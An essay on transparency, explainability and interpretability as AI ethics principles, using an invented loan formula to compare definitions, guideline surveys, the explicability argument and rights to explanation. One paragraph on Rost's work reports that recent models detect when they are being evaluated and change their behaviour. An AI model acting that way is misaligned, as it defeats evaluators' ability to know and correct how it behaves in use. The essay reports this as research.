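# Transparency, explainability and interpretability as principles of ethical AI, and the gap between the principles and the technical research

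## What the three terms mean and how they became principles

Transparency, interpretability and explainability are related properties that people want artificial intelligence (AI) systems to have, so that those who build, oversee or are affected by a system can find out what it does and why. They appear, often under a single heading, in the many ethical guidelines for AI that governments, companies and professional bodies have issued since 2016. Computer scientists have also developed a research field, explainable AI (XAI), that creates and tests methods for explaining AI systems. Researchers disagree about how well the field serves the principles. Critics say it stays within computer science and draws too little on psychology, philosophy, sociology and law, whose scholars have long studied what explanations are and who needs them.

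To judge that complaint, we need to know what the principles require, but their terms are loosely defined. In the survey chapter *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt finds no broadly agreed definitions of the main terms and warns that any convention for using them may contradict other work. An invented example helps to distinguish the terms.

### An invented loan decision

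Imagine a lender that scores every applicant with one formula:

score = 80 − 10L − 20D − 30LD

L is 1 if the applicant has a low income, D is 1 if the applicant has high debt, and each is 0 otherwise. The last term therefore affects the score only when the applicant has both. Only four scores are possible, and the lender approves anyone who scores 65 or more.

| Applicant | Calculation | Score | Decision |
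|---|---|---|---|
| Neither low income nor high debt | 80 | 80 | Approve |
| Low income only | 80 − 10 | 70 | Approve |
| High debt only | 80 − 20 | 60 | Refuse |
| Low income and high debt | 80 − 10 − 20 − 30 | 20 | Refuse |

The applicant in this story has a low income and high debt, scores 20, and is refused. No real lender works this way, as far as anyone knows. The formula is useful here because a reader can check every claim about it by hand.

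### The terms, and who uses them differently

Transparency means that information is available about an AI system, how it was made, how it is used and the organisation behind it. For the loan, that covers whether the applicant learns that a formula made the decision, who wrote it, which records it used and who answers for mistakes. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns inputs into outputs, either because of its design or by studying its internals. The loan formula is about as interpretable as a model can be. Explainability is the ability to give a person an understandable account of why a system produced a given output, such as a letter telling the applicant that low income and high debt together brought the score down to 20.

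A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. If the lender keeps its formula secret, the formula is still interpretable but the lender is not transparent. If the lender switches to a neural network with millions of learned numbers and publishes them all, it discloses a great deal, but nobody can follow how the network reaches its decisions. The lender could then buy separate software that writes a clear letter explaining each decision. Applicants would get their explanations, but the network would be no easier to follow, and the letters might not be accurate.

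Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) coined the term "explicability" in *AI4People*, an ethical framework for AI, and added it to four older principles from bioethics. It combines intelligibility (how does the system work?) with accountability (who is responsible for how it works?). It covers more than explainability, because a perfect account of why the applicant scored 20 would provide intelligibility but not accountability.

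Other authors define the terms differently. Mittelstadt treats interpretability as a matter of how the model functions and behaves, and transparency as a matter of how people design, test, deploy and govern it. In a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, as Mittelstadt reports it, "algorithmic transparency" is part of interpretability and means understanding the algorithm that trained the model. It is listed alongside "simulatability" (grasping how the whole model works) and "decomposability" (understanding its separate components). So one reader may take a demand for transparency to be about the lender's management, and another may take it to be about the training code. "Explanation" is used just as broadly. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute list six kinds, again by Mittelstadt's account. One gives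 the rationale for a decision, but others cover much of what Mittelstadt calls transparency, including who is responsible for the system and what the lender did about fairness, safety and social impact.

*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) sets out seven definitions of transparency from different parts of the literature. In public policy, it means telling consumers, in language they understand, how their data is used. For researchers concerned with reproducibility, it means publishing whatever others need to repeat a system's performance, and for those who study fairness, it means disclosing how a system represents and treats different groups. Mei and colleagues think this confusion leads policymakers to make vague demands and practitioners to devise solutions that may miss the concern behind them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*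 (2026) still distinguishes three things called transparency, each under different rules, and only one of them is the interpretability of the model.

Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, make the related point that XAI addresses only part of transparency because it focuses on the model. They would also consider trade secrets, the risk that people game a system once they know its rules, the public's basic understanding of data and algorithms, and the markets that personal data passes through before it reaches a model. The applicant might understand the loan formula completely and still not know where the lender got the debt figure.

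### Where opacity comes from

A system is opaque when people cannot find out or understand how it reaches its outputs. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine 'thinks'* traced opacity to three sources, which later writers often refer to.

The simplest source of opacity is secrecy. A company or a state hides how its system works, and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) says the aim is usually self-protection but may be deliberate deception. Opacity also comes from a lack of technical training, because reading and writing code is a specialist skill. A third source is the scale of the model. Machine learning adjusts a very large number of quantities at once until the outputs are right, and nothing in that procedure forces the result into steps a person would recognise as reasons. This is an obstacle even for specialists with full access. Burrell, quoted in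 *Data over dialogue* (2025), contrasts this kind of optimisation with "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

The loan formula can suffer from the first two of these, but hardly from scale. If the lender hides the formula, publishing a single line of text would let the applicant see it. If the lender prints it on the refusal letter, an applicant who has never learned algebra gains little, but a sentence of plain English would explain it. With the neural network, neither publication nor plain English is enough by itself, because someone must first work out what there is to explain.

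Burrell separated the sources of opacity because they need different remedies. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adopts that reasoning and illustrates secrecy with COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS is a statistical model that any reviewer with the right training could assess if trade-secret protection didn't prevent it, and a law forcing disclosure would remove that obstacle. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* argues that systems able to explain themselves can help with lack of training and with scale, but that secrecy is harder to solve and in some cases people may not want it solved. Together, the two arguments suggest that XAI can plausibly address lack of training and scale but can do very little about secrecy, since a company can run excellent explanation software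 in-house and show the public nothing.

Later authors have classified opacity differently. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguished in 2019 between models that are too complex for anyone to follow and models that are closed to people without proprietary access. Her distinction leaves out opacity that comes from people's lack of training. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) keeps three types but defines them differently: "shallow" opacity comes from power structures, "standard" opacity from the method of processing, and "deep" opacity from what the data contain and what new methods or additional data could later extract from them.

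Rost's addition is the more troubling one. Recent models can detect when they are being evaluated, with an accuracy that Rost puts at close to 80 per cent, and they adjust their behaviour, so an inspector who holds all the weights and training logs may still be unable to tell what a model will do in use. Rost was the only rater of the six governance arrangements and offers the typology as a set of hypotheses, so its categories may not last. But the observation about evaluations does not depend on them, and Burrell's 2016 scheme had no category for this obstacle.

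### How transparency came to head the lists

The word "transparency" was in use before it was applied to AI. Larsson and Heintz find that its use in academic journals rose steadily from the 1990s, when anti-corruption campaigners adopted it and a series of financial crises made it a catchword in economic debate. They also point out that the word is a metaphor. People commonly speak of knowing as seeing, so "transparency" sounds good before anyone has specified what is to be seen, and "black box" sounds bad for the same reason.

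The standard evidence for transparency's place in AI ethics is a count by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). They gathered 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. Private companies had produced 19 and government agencies 18, with the rest coming from universities, international organisations, professional societies and others. They coded the contents and identified eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but transparency appeared in 73, ahead of justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

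The figure of 73 counts documents under a heading that combines eight codes: transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing". A company's promise to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot counts the same as an agency's call for every automated decision to be explained, so the figure does not measure how many documents wanted explanations of decisions. Pooling alone does not explain why transparency came first, since the justice heading combines about twice as many codes and came second. Accountability is half of what Floridi and colleagues meant by explicability, but the coding puts explicability under transparency and accountability under responsibility.

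Jobin and colleagues found that most documents that gave a reason for transparency presented it as a way to reduce harm and improve AI. Some stressed its legal benefits or its power to foster trust, and a few connected it with dialogue, participation and democracy. These aims require different kinds of transparency. An auditor who studied the loan formula and reported privately to the lender might reduce harm without the applicant knowing. An applicant who wants to dispute the refusal needs something specific enough to dispute. Trust differs from the other aims because a reassuring letter could produce it even if the letter was false.

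The documents differed on what should be disclosed. Their lists included the use of AI, source code, the use of data, the evidence for using AI, its limitations, its possible impact, who is responsible for it and how much money was invested in it. The proposed methods differed by type of organisation. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main proponents of independent audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. Jobin and colleagues don't explain this difference, but they mention an existing suspicion that companies used ethical guidelines to make a social problem look technical or to avoid regulation. A more charitable explanation is that each organisation proposed what it knew how to do. In either case, industry favoured the kind of transparency that XAI could most readily supply.

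Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, repeated the exercise on 200 documents from 37 countries and found 17 principles. They grouped transparency with explainability and auditability, and this group was the main concern of governmental institutions, appearing in 89.5 per cent of their documents. A preprint version (2024) calls the group the most cited principle overall, which implies a share of at least 78 per cent, the figure it gives for the group headed by reliability. Transparency was not among the ten most cited principles in 2014. Accountability led in 2017, and transparency had become the dominant concern by 2018.

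Why it rose is harder to establish. Corrêa and colleagues list events that may have drawn attention to AI ethics in those years, including the 2016 finding that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones, and the Cambridge Analytica affair of 2018, in which personal data was used for political advertising without consent. But those scandals concerned discrimination and privacy, so they could as easily have pushed fairness or privacy to the top. A less flattering explanation in the preprint is that machine learning researchers already had some techniques for interpretability, and it is more comfortable to express concern about a problem one has some idea how to solve. This is conjecture, though it fits with the private sector's preference for technical solutions.

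The same review shows that documents counted as supporting transparency can ask for different things. Corrêa and colleagues compare two of them, a framework from the Tencent Research Institute in China and a guide by the accounting firm PwC. Tencent's framework includes algorithmic audits and a right to know. PwC's guide includes neither, and asks instead that people be able "to look under the hood" and receive explanations tailored to their role, whether regulator, data scientist or customer.

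Whether transparency ranks first also depends on who is counting and how. In a 2020 study of 36 documents by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, transparency and explainability appeared in 94 per cent, placing fourth behind fairness, privacy and accountability. In the same year, Thilo Hagendorff found transparency in 68 per cent of 21 documents, behind privacy, accountability and justice (in place of fairness), at 77 per cent each. Corrêa and colleagues report both results. *Toward Effective AI Governance* (2025), a review of earlier reviews, ranks transparency and privacy joint first. It lists explainability separately, behind transparency, privacy, fairness and accountability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* counts transparency among four principles that have carried over into legislation.

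Charters on AI ethics rarely use the vocabulary of the people who build explanation tools. *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) analysed the text of 436 charters and manifestos and found words for fairness and bias in 48 per cent of them. The terms it used to represent explainable AI, "xai", "lime" and "shap", appeared in 4 per cent. The last two are names of well-known explanation methods, so the figure reflects the use of technical vocabulary and not the share of documents that ask for explanations. Practical guidance was scarce in general. Corrêa and colleagues found practical implementations in about 2 per cent of their sample, and a 2022 study of 70 guidelines by Franzke, cited in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025), concluded that they largely ignore how to apply ethical principles to the use of technology.

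### The OECD, UNESCO and the EU expert group

Three international texts set out the principle in negotiated wording. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has a principle titled *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*. Under its current wording, those who develop and operate AI should foster a general understanding of their systems and make people aware when they are dealing with one. They should also provide, "where feasible and useful", plain information about the data, factors or logic behind an output, "to enable those affected by an AI system to understand the output". People harmed by the output should also get information that lets them challenge it.

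The OECD's accompanying rationale distinguishes the two terms in the title. Transparency means disclosing that AI is in use and how people develop, train and deploy it, but generally not disclosing source code or proprietary datasets. Explainability means enabling the people affected to understand how a system arrived at an outcome. The OECD concedes that requiring explainability may reduce accuracy, because a model may have to use few enough variables for humans to follow, and that it may harm privacy or security and impose costs on small firms. Under this text, the invented lender should tell the applicant that a formula was involved and, if feasible, that income and debt were the factors that counted, but it could keep the formula secret.

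UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The Recommendation also treats transparency and explainability as a single principle, one of ten.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI used both the older word, transparency, and the new coinage, explicability, in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019. Larsson and Heintz note that transparency is one of the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The group wanted, among other things, traceability, meaning a record of the datasets and processes behind a decision, including how people gathered and labelled the data. Mittelstadt points out that without such a record, nobody can compute an explanation afterwards. The group placed its ethical principles above the seven requirements, and *The generative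 AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students* lists these principles as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Within five months of Floridi and colleagues' article, their word had thus moved from an academic framework into guidelines written for the European Commission.

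## The argument that the other principles depend on explicability

Floridi chaired AI4People and also sat on the European Commission's expert group, which must have helped the term "explicability" spread. The term also came with an argument that people cannot apply any other ethical principle to an AI system unless they can understand the system and know who is accountable for it. If that is right, transparency deserves its high place on so many lists of principles even if it has no value in itself.

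### Six documents and a fifth principle

Floridi and colleagues published the argument in 2018, and Floridi and Cowls repeated it with small changes in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019). Both articles compare the same six sets of principles, which came from a 2017 conference at Asilomar, the Montreal Declaration, the engineers' association IEEE, a European Commission ethics group, a committee of the UK House of Lords, and the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups. The six sets contain 47 principles in total, excluding items about research practice and the Partnership's internal aims.

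Most of the 47 principles in the six documents fitted under four that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out for medicine: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (respecting people's power to decide for themselves) and justice (sharing benefits and burdens fairly). "Well-being" went under beneficence, for example, and privacy under non-maleficence. The four did not cover one demand made in all six documents, that people be able to understand how AI systems make decisions and hold someone to account for them. Floridi and Cowls explain the gap by asking whether "we" are the doctor or the patient. The answer depends on who "we" are, because a small fraction of humanity develops technologies that change almost everyone's life, and at best only experts can follow how they work.

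The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the 2019 account, only the IEEE document used a word for each half of explicability, "transparency" and "accountability". The others referred to transparency, intelligibility, or being "understandable and interpretable". (The 2018 article gives the European group's word as "accountability" instead.) So Floridi and colleagues did most of the work of combining the two halves themselves. Floridi and Cowls also acknowledge that all six documents came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies. Counting documents can show that organisations asked for something, but not that it is an ethical principle in its own right.

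### The argument, one principle at a time

Beneficence and non-maleficence are said to depend on explicability because anyone with a duty to do good and avoid harm must find out which of the two their system is doing, and so must understand what it does. That is hard to deny, but knowing what a system does is different from knowing how it works. The formula alone would be little help to a regulator who wanted to know whether the invented lender was harming people. The regulator would need to know who had been refused and whether they would have repaid.

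Sometimes, though, the records are misleading. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (Adams, 2023) discusses a well-known model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The model learned from hospital data that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true in the data because the hospital had sent them to intensive care. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent those patients home. Testing the model on more of the same data would not have exposed the mistake, so somebody had to look at what the model had learned. Lenders face a similar problem. The lender in our example refuses everyone with high debt, so its records can never show whether those people would have repaid.

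The autonomy step depends on Floridi and Cowls's "decide-to-delegate" model, in which people should choose which decisions to hand over to machines and should be able to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. To choose sensibly, they need to know how the AI would act in their place. The table of four decisions shows them everything the loan formula would do, even if they have never seen the formula. Nobody could write such a table for a neural network with millions of possible inputs, so people need some understanding of how the network works instead.

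But here the lender delegates, not the applicant, so the autonomy step supports explaining the system to the people who use it. Robbins (2019) goes further in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* and holds that explanations are not for the people whom the algorithm judges.

For justice, the 2018 article argues that society must hold people and organisations accountable when an AI system does damage, and that this takes "some understanding" of why the damage occurred. The 2019 version says that we must know whom to hold accountable, and it requires "adequate understanding". Suppose that the applicant's high debt is a clerical error, and that they would have got the loan with the correct record. Someone has to trace the refusal back to the debt record to see that the fault lies with whoever supplied it, not with whoever wrote the formula, so responsibility does depend on explanation here.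 The argument is weaker for fair distribution, since a regulator can count how many low-income applicants get loans without knowing why each decision was made.

So the argument shows that people need evidence about a system before they can apply the other principles to it. An explanation of the model is one source of that evidence, and in cases like the pneumonia model it may be the only good one.

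### A principle or a means

If explicability matters because it serves the other four principles, it is fair to ask why it should be a fifth. Floridi's own work gives some grounds for doubt. Turilli and Floridi (2009), in *The ethics of information transparency*, had called transparency a "pro-ethical condition", meaning that it can enable or impair ethical principles but is not one itself. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, described explicability as a "second order principle" and noted that an explicable system may still damage people's autonomy.

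Critics conclude that the four older principles are enough. *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Ursin, Timmermann and Steger, 2022) examined the views of professional bodies in radiology. According to Adams, it found that the older principles already require everything that explicability would add. Under these principles, doctors must explain their reasoning to prevent harm, discuss it honestly to respect autonomy, and let patients appeal as a matter of justice.

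Cortese, Cozman and colleagues (2022), in *Should explainability be a fifth ethical principle in AI ethics?*, extend this conclusion beyond medicine. They take a principle to be a general norm that justifies more specific rules, whereas explainability is itself justified by the other four principles. They call it an "epistemic requirement", meaning something people may need to know to act on a principle. They doubt that the lack of an explanation would be a reason to reject a system for timing traffic lights that did a great deal of good and no harm. They also reinterpret the supposed conflict between accuracy and explainability as a conflict between beneficence and whichever other principle made the explanation necessary.

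Cortese and colleagues admit that it is often hard to tell whether a system is harmless without understanding it. Software that moves urgent scans to the front of a radiologist's queue looks safe, but the delays might fall mostly on one group of patients. This gives the dispute some practical importance. If explicability is a principle, a lender with an opaque model has to justify the opacity from the start. If it is only a means, someone who objects to the model must first connect the opacity to harm, injustice or lost autonomy, and the opacity may hide the evidence. Critics could reply that a risk of injustice is enough to require explicability, in which case the two sides would ask much the same of the lender.

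Adams defends explicability as a fifth principle by disputing the critics' idea of what a principle is. In an earlier version of Beauchamp and Childress's theory, principles stood midway between moral theories and practical rules, and they qualified as principles because people with different theories could accept them. Adams argues that explicability passes that test because, on any plausible theory, professionals must understand their tools if we are to hold them responsible for the results. Joseph DeMarco also set a precedent in 2005 when he proposed a "mutuality principle" for bioethics, under which people should look for ways to make the basic moral values support one another instead of accepting conflicts between them. This principle is about the other four principles and does not follow from them.

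Adams's defence shows that a supporting norm can count as a principle, but its standard is easy to meet. Any plausible moral theory would also require professionals to test their tools and keep records, and nothing in the defence would exclude those requirements from the list of principles.

Adams also considers the objection that doctors' decisions are opaque too, so either ordinary medicine violates the principle or the principle applies a double standard. Adams replies that even when doctors cannot state their reasons, other people can often find them in the training and social norms that shaped the decision. People also shape AI models, by defining features and adjusting thresholds, but Adams does not think this ties an AI's outputs to social norms as dependably. This reply is more convincing for a loan officer who follows the bank's manual than for one who acts on a hunch.

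*The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) treats explicability both as a prima facie duty, meaning one that binds unless something weightier overrides it, and as instrumental to autonomy and trustworthiness. Philosophers usually give the four bioethical principles the same prima facie status. For Cheon, the duty arises only where the stakes are moral, so it covers a system that assesses loan applications but not AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Accuracy in diagnosis, speed in an emergency or a job applicant's privacy can each override it. Cheon's position seems the most workable because it requires anyone who wants to use an opaque system to justify doing so, without claiming that explanations are good in themselves.

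On this position, someone still has to say what each explanation is for. Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation needs and ethical demands*, also deny that explainability is a value in itself, and they object to the slogan "only explainable AI is good AI". They ask when an explanation is morally obligatory, when it helps a particular person and for what purpose, and what would make it a good one in light of both. They find that people rarely address these questions directly and tend to fall back on their original reasons for developing XAI, so "users' needs" remains vague. *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI* (2025), which applies the enabling argument to household AI, shows why this vagueness matters, since a generic or technical explanation may be useless to a child, an elderly person or someone who is neurodivergent.

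Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) turn explicability's supporting role into an engineering procedure in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. Safety engineers write "assurance cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system such as an aircraft is acceptably safe. Porter and colleagues adapt the method to ethics, using an imaginary robo-taxi service as their example. Developers have to support a claim under each of the four bioethical principles. Transparency is the "+1" in their "4+1" principles, and it applies to the argument as well as to the taxi, so that outsiders can challenge both.

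Researchers have concentrated on explicability, the supporting principle. Morley and colleagues reviewed 425 sources in search of tools to help developers apply the five principles. They found the most tools for explicability at the testing stage, and most of those were statistical methods that explain a model's outputs after the fact. Almost all the tools for beneficence were for early planning. They suggest that explicability attracted so much work partly because it looked mathematically tractable and partly because it seemed to serve every other principle. They conclude that explicability tools may be necessary but are not sufficient, because they do little to help developers give people meaningful explanations or more control over what a system infers about them.

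### Whether understanding and responsibility can come apart

Explicability has two parts, intelligibility and accountability, and a system can have the first without the second. If an anonymous website published the loan formula, anyone could work through it, but a refused applicant would have nobody to complain to.

Someone can also be held responsible for a decision that nobody understands. Floridi and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from Roman law under which whoever benefits from a situation must also bear its costs. The lender would then compensate the applicant with the false debt record even if nobody could explain the score. Floridi and colleagues also recommend compulsory liability insurance and an AI ombudsperson. They want courts to be able to scrutinise algorithms, and where disclosure would be too dangerous they propose zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim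 about a system without revealing the system.

But compensation is only one part of accountability. Adams points out that opaque models also make it difficult to punish those at fault and to prevent a repetition. Both require someone to know what went wrong, and Floridi and colleagues expect that any system of redress will probably rely on their proposed framework for explanations. So the two halves of explicability are fairly easy to separate when deciding who pays compensation, but much harder to separate when deciding who was to blame or what to fix.

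Adams cites a 2020 proposal by Michele Loi and colleagues to replace the single principle of explicability with separate principles of control, transparency and accountability. Combining intelligibility and accountability in one principle risks losing sight of accountability. *Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* endorses explicability as an additional principle, but it describes the question of who is responsible as a dimension of intelligibility. It then says that explicability opens the "black box" by making the system's decision process understandable. This description leaves out accountability and covers only intelligibility, the part that explanation software can supply.

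### Trust and trustworthiness

Floridi and colleagues also value explicability as "a critical tool to build public trust". This common idea is called the "explainability-trust hypothesis", and *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) discusses it. Experiments can measure whether explanations raise trust, but more trust is not always an improvement.

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever the person trusts, and people often trust the wrong things. If the applicant learns that the lender subtracts 30 extra points from people who have both low income and high debt, and that the lender cannot say why, the applicant would be right to trust the lender less. An accurate explanation of a bad system ought to reduce trust in it, so a lender that only wants to be trusted has a reason not to give one. Cheon accepts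 that winning people's trust may be good for business but denies that this creates any moral duty to explain. The moral duty is to make systems that deserve trust.

Some writers doubt that software can deserve trust. Philosophers generally distinguish trust from mere reliance, and Cheon quotes Annette Baier's remark that trust can be betrayed, "not just disappointed". Cheon also adopts Karen Jones's account, on which trustworthy people are competent and treat someone's reliance on them as a compelling reason to act. A program may be competent, but it cannot respond to reliance in this way. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the Commission's expert group, has dismissed "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense, while others have tried to adapt theories of trust to machines.

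Cheon argues that the thing to trust or distrust is the whole arrangement of software, designers, operators and regulators. People can reasonably trust a pill when nobody knows how it works, if the bodies that test it are sound. Cheon considers lending different because applicants expect a fair process as well as a correct result, and nobody can confirm that an opaque process is fair. This is a good reason to want the model explained. But applicants also need the lender to correct a false debt record when someone points it out, and no explanation of the model can show that the lender will do so.

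Researchers don't agree on what warrants trust in AI. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two conferences on AI ethics and fairness, finds seven themes in how researchers understand trustworthiness. One is transparency as the foundation of trustworthiness, and another is justified reliance on a system's reliability and technical robustness. Porter and colleagues do not make trust a principle. They think meeting the other principles would plausibly give people good grounds for trust.

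*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that trust may have to come before explanation. It models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge and finds that an explanation can fail even when the explainer knows everything relevant, communicates perfectly and has the same interests as the listener. Explaining may even be harder for people who know more. This result is theoretical and may not describe real conversations well. If it does hold, some trust in AI will always have to rest on something other than explanation, such as test results or the operator's record.

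## The argument that people are owed an explanation

Suppose the lender had excellent test results and a clean record, so that everyone had good reason to trust it. The refused applicant might still want to know why they were refused, and some philosophers think the lender owes them an explanation, much as it owes its staff their wages. If these philosophers are right, the lender cannot withhold explanations merely because they cost more than they bring in.

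### Explanation as a right

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, whose protagonist, Josef K., is arrested and executed without learning the charge or the rules. Something similar happened to teachers in Washington, D.C., after the city introduced a rating model called IMPACT in 2009. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

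Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on the discretion of decision-makers. Such limits are a burden, so anyone who proposes one has to justify it. The argument has four premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in being able to speak and act for themselves within institutions that they cannot avoid.
2. Opaque institutions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
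4. The cost of explanations is tolerable, meaning that nobody could reasonably reject a rule that required them.

Vredenburgh calls this interest "informed self-advocacy". It includes having a say in what the rules are, adjusting one's behaviour to them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. These abilities support one another. For example, a person has little reason to spend two years qualifying for a loan if a clerical error could ruin the plan and nobody would correct it.

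The interest in self-advocacy is strong only where some people make rules for others who cannot reasonably opt out. Private companies meet this condition if they distribute things people need for a fair chance in life, such as credit, one of Vredenburgh's examples. A bank would therefore owe explanations that a private golf club would not. The argument also applies beyond AI, since a welfare office with secret rules threatens self-advocacy in the same way as an opaque model.

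A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that people only need evidence that something has gone wrong, which is easier to supply than an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. The applications included personality tests, and Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, heard from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Nobody explained the rejections, but the score was enough for Behm's father to file a discrimination complaint with the federal employment agency.

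The father, however, was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh argues that most people would not know what to do with a "red" score. Someone who loses a job because of a poor credit score is unlikely to know that the employer used it as a sign of trustworthiness, let alone that credit scores are a doubtful sign of it. To challenge the decision, that person needs to know why the employer used the score.

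### Contestation and recourse

The refused applicant could use an explanation for contestation, which means challenging the decision as wrong, or for recourse, which means acting to get a different decision next time. Vredenburgh thinks these call for different kinds of explanation. Contestation requires a "normative" explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons that are supposed to justify it, while recourse requires a causal explanation of what the applicant would have to do to get a better result.

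To contest the refusal, the applicant needs to know that the lender recorded a low income and high debt, where each record came from, and whom to ask for a correction. Correcting a false debt record would get the loan approved, but correcting a false income record would raise the score only to 60, which is still too low. So the applicant also needs to know enough about the rule to tell which mistake to dispute.

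Even if both records are correct, the applicant can object to the rule, especially the extra 30-point deduction. The lender would have to justify that deduction, for example with figures on how often people with both a low income and high debt fail to repay.

For recourse, one sentence might be enough: "If you pay off your debt, you will qualify, even on your present income." The applicant doesn't need to know who supplied the records or whether the extra deduction is fair. But the advice must concern something the applicant can change, and the lender must keep the rule in place long enough for the change to count. If the lender had refused the loan because of the applicant's age, the applicant would have good reason to contest the decision but could not change the fact it was based on.

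One explanation can sometimes serve both purposes. An applicant who has no debt but is advised to pay it off will realise that a record is wrong. But that advice would not help someone who thinks the rule is unfair, and an applicant who reads a full defence of the rule might still not know how to qualify.

Lenders may object that people will game any rule they know. Vredenburgh answers that institutions should explain what causes the outcomes they want, such as loan repayment, and not just which signs they measure. If a university ranking rewards recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare, a university can climb the ranking by building them without making its students better off. People who know what causes an outcome have a reason to work on those causes.

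This works only if the rule rewards the causes. In the loan example, an applicant could move the debt into a relative's name and score 70 without becoming more able to repay. The lender's worry is fair, but the lender could address it by checking debt records more carefully. Keeping the rule secret would also hurt applicants who would have paid off their debts honestly.

### What a right to explanation would cost

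Explaining every decision in terms that suit each person would be expensive, because the lender would have to collect information about applicants' needs and document its decisions in minute detail. A general leaflet would be cheaper but might help nobody. Vredenburgh proposes that decision-makers give people a high-level description of the rules and free access to an expert who can help them use it.

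Caseworkers in welfare offices already explain some decisions to claimants. When Indiana tried automating welfare eligibility decisions, claimants received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker to ask which document or signature was missing.

A general description of how a system works can be enough to expose a mistake. Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for overpaid welfare claimants by assuming that they had earned their annual income evenly across the year. Many had seasonal or insecure work, so the system overestimated their earnings in the weeks when they earned little and sent them false debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could dispute the notices without knowing exactly how the system had handled their own cases.

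But free experts also make explanations less necessary. An advocate who saw hundreds of cases like Behm's could notice a pattern and complain about it without an explanation of any of them. US discrimination law, which Vredenburgh cites with approval, works similarly, in that an employer has to justify its practice only after statistics have raised a suspicion. The case for explaining every decision is stronger when someone wants to correct a single mistake, because an advocate can't find a pattern in one wrong debt record.

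Some models are too complex for any short description to be accurate, and a misleading one could make people think they understand a decision when they don't. Vredenburgh would allow rougher descriptions when an institution distributes benefits. But when it distributes harms or entitlements and the stakes are high, Vredenburgh argues that the right to an explanation rules out opaque procedures that leave people no chance to learn how to comply. Vredenburgh reads US law as treating credit as an entitlement and requiring lenders to give the "principal reasons" for every adverse decision. On that view, a lender that could not explain its neural network might have to stop using it.

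Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that, in most cases, people have no right to most kinds of explanation. They reject both a right to have specific bureaucratic decisions explained and a right to a higher-level explanation, which is close to the right Vredenburgh proposes. Even if there is no general moral right to explanations, legislators could still have good reasons to require them for particular decisions, such as those about credit.

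### Explanation as a duty of the powerful

Vredenburgh's right to explanation belongs to the person a decision affects. Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that the powerful owe explanations primarily to the whole political community. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Some of those who hold power also govern, meaning they settle, implement and enforce an institution's norms.

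Power threatens individual liberty, equality between people and a community's control over its own affairs, even when its holders use it for good ends. Lazar therefore thinks that those who govern must also follow proper procedures and have the right to govern. Lazar's "publicity requirement" is that people must be able to find out whether those who govern meet these conditions.

Lazar argues that authority is hardly authority if nobody can verify it, and gives the example of a town that wants 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies only them, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, a constable tells a resident to pick up some litter. The town did appoint the constable, but the constable cannot prove it, and Lazar doubts that the order gives the resident any reason to obey.

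For Lazar, the explanation should let a reasonably competent citizen learn which rules the system applied, what data it used, whether it treated similar cases alike, whether a small change in the data would have reversed a decision, and who was responsible. It does not have to include the technical details of the model. The powerful also do not have to explain every decision, as long as they can explain one when asked.

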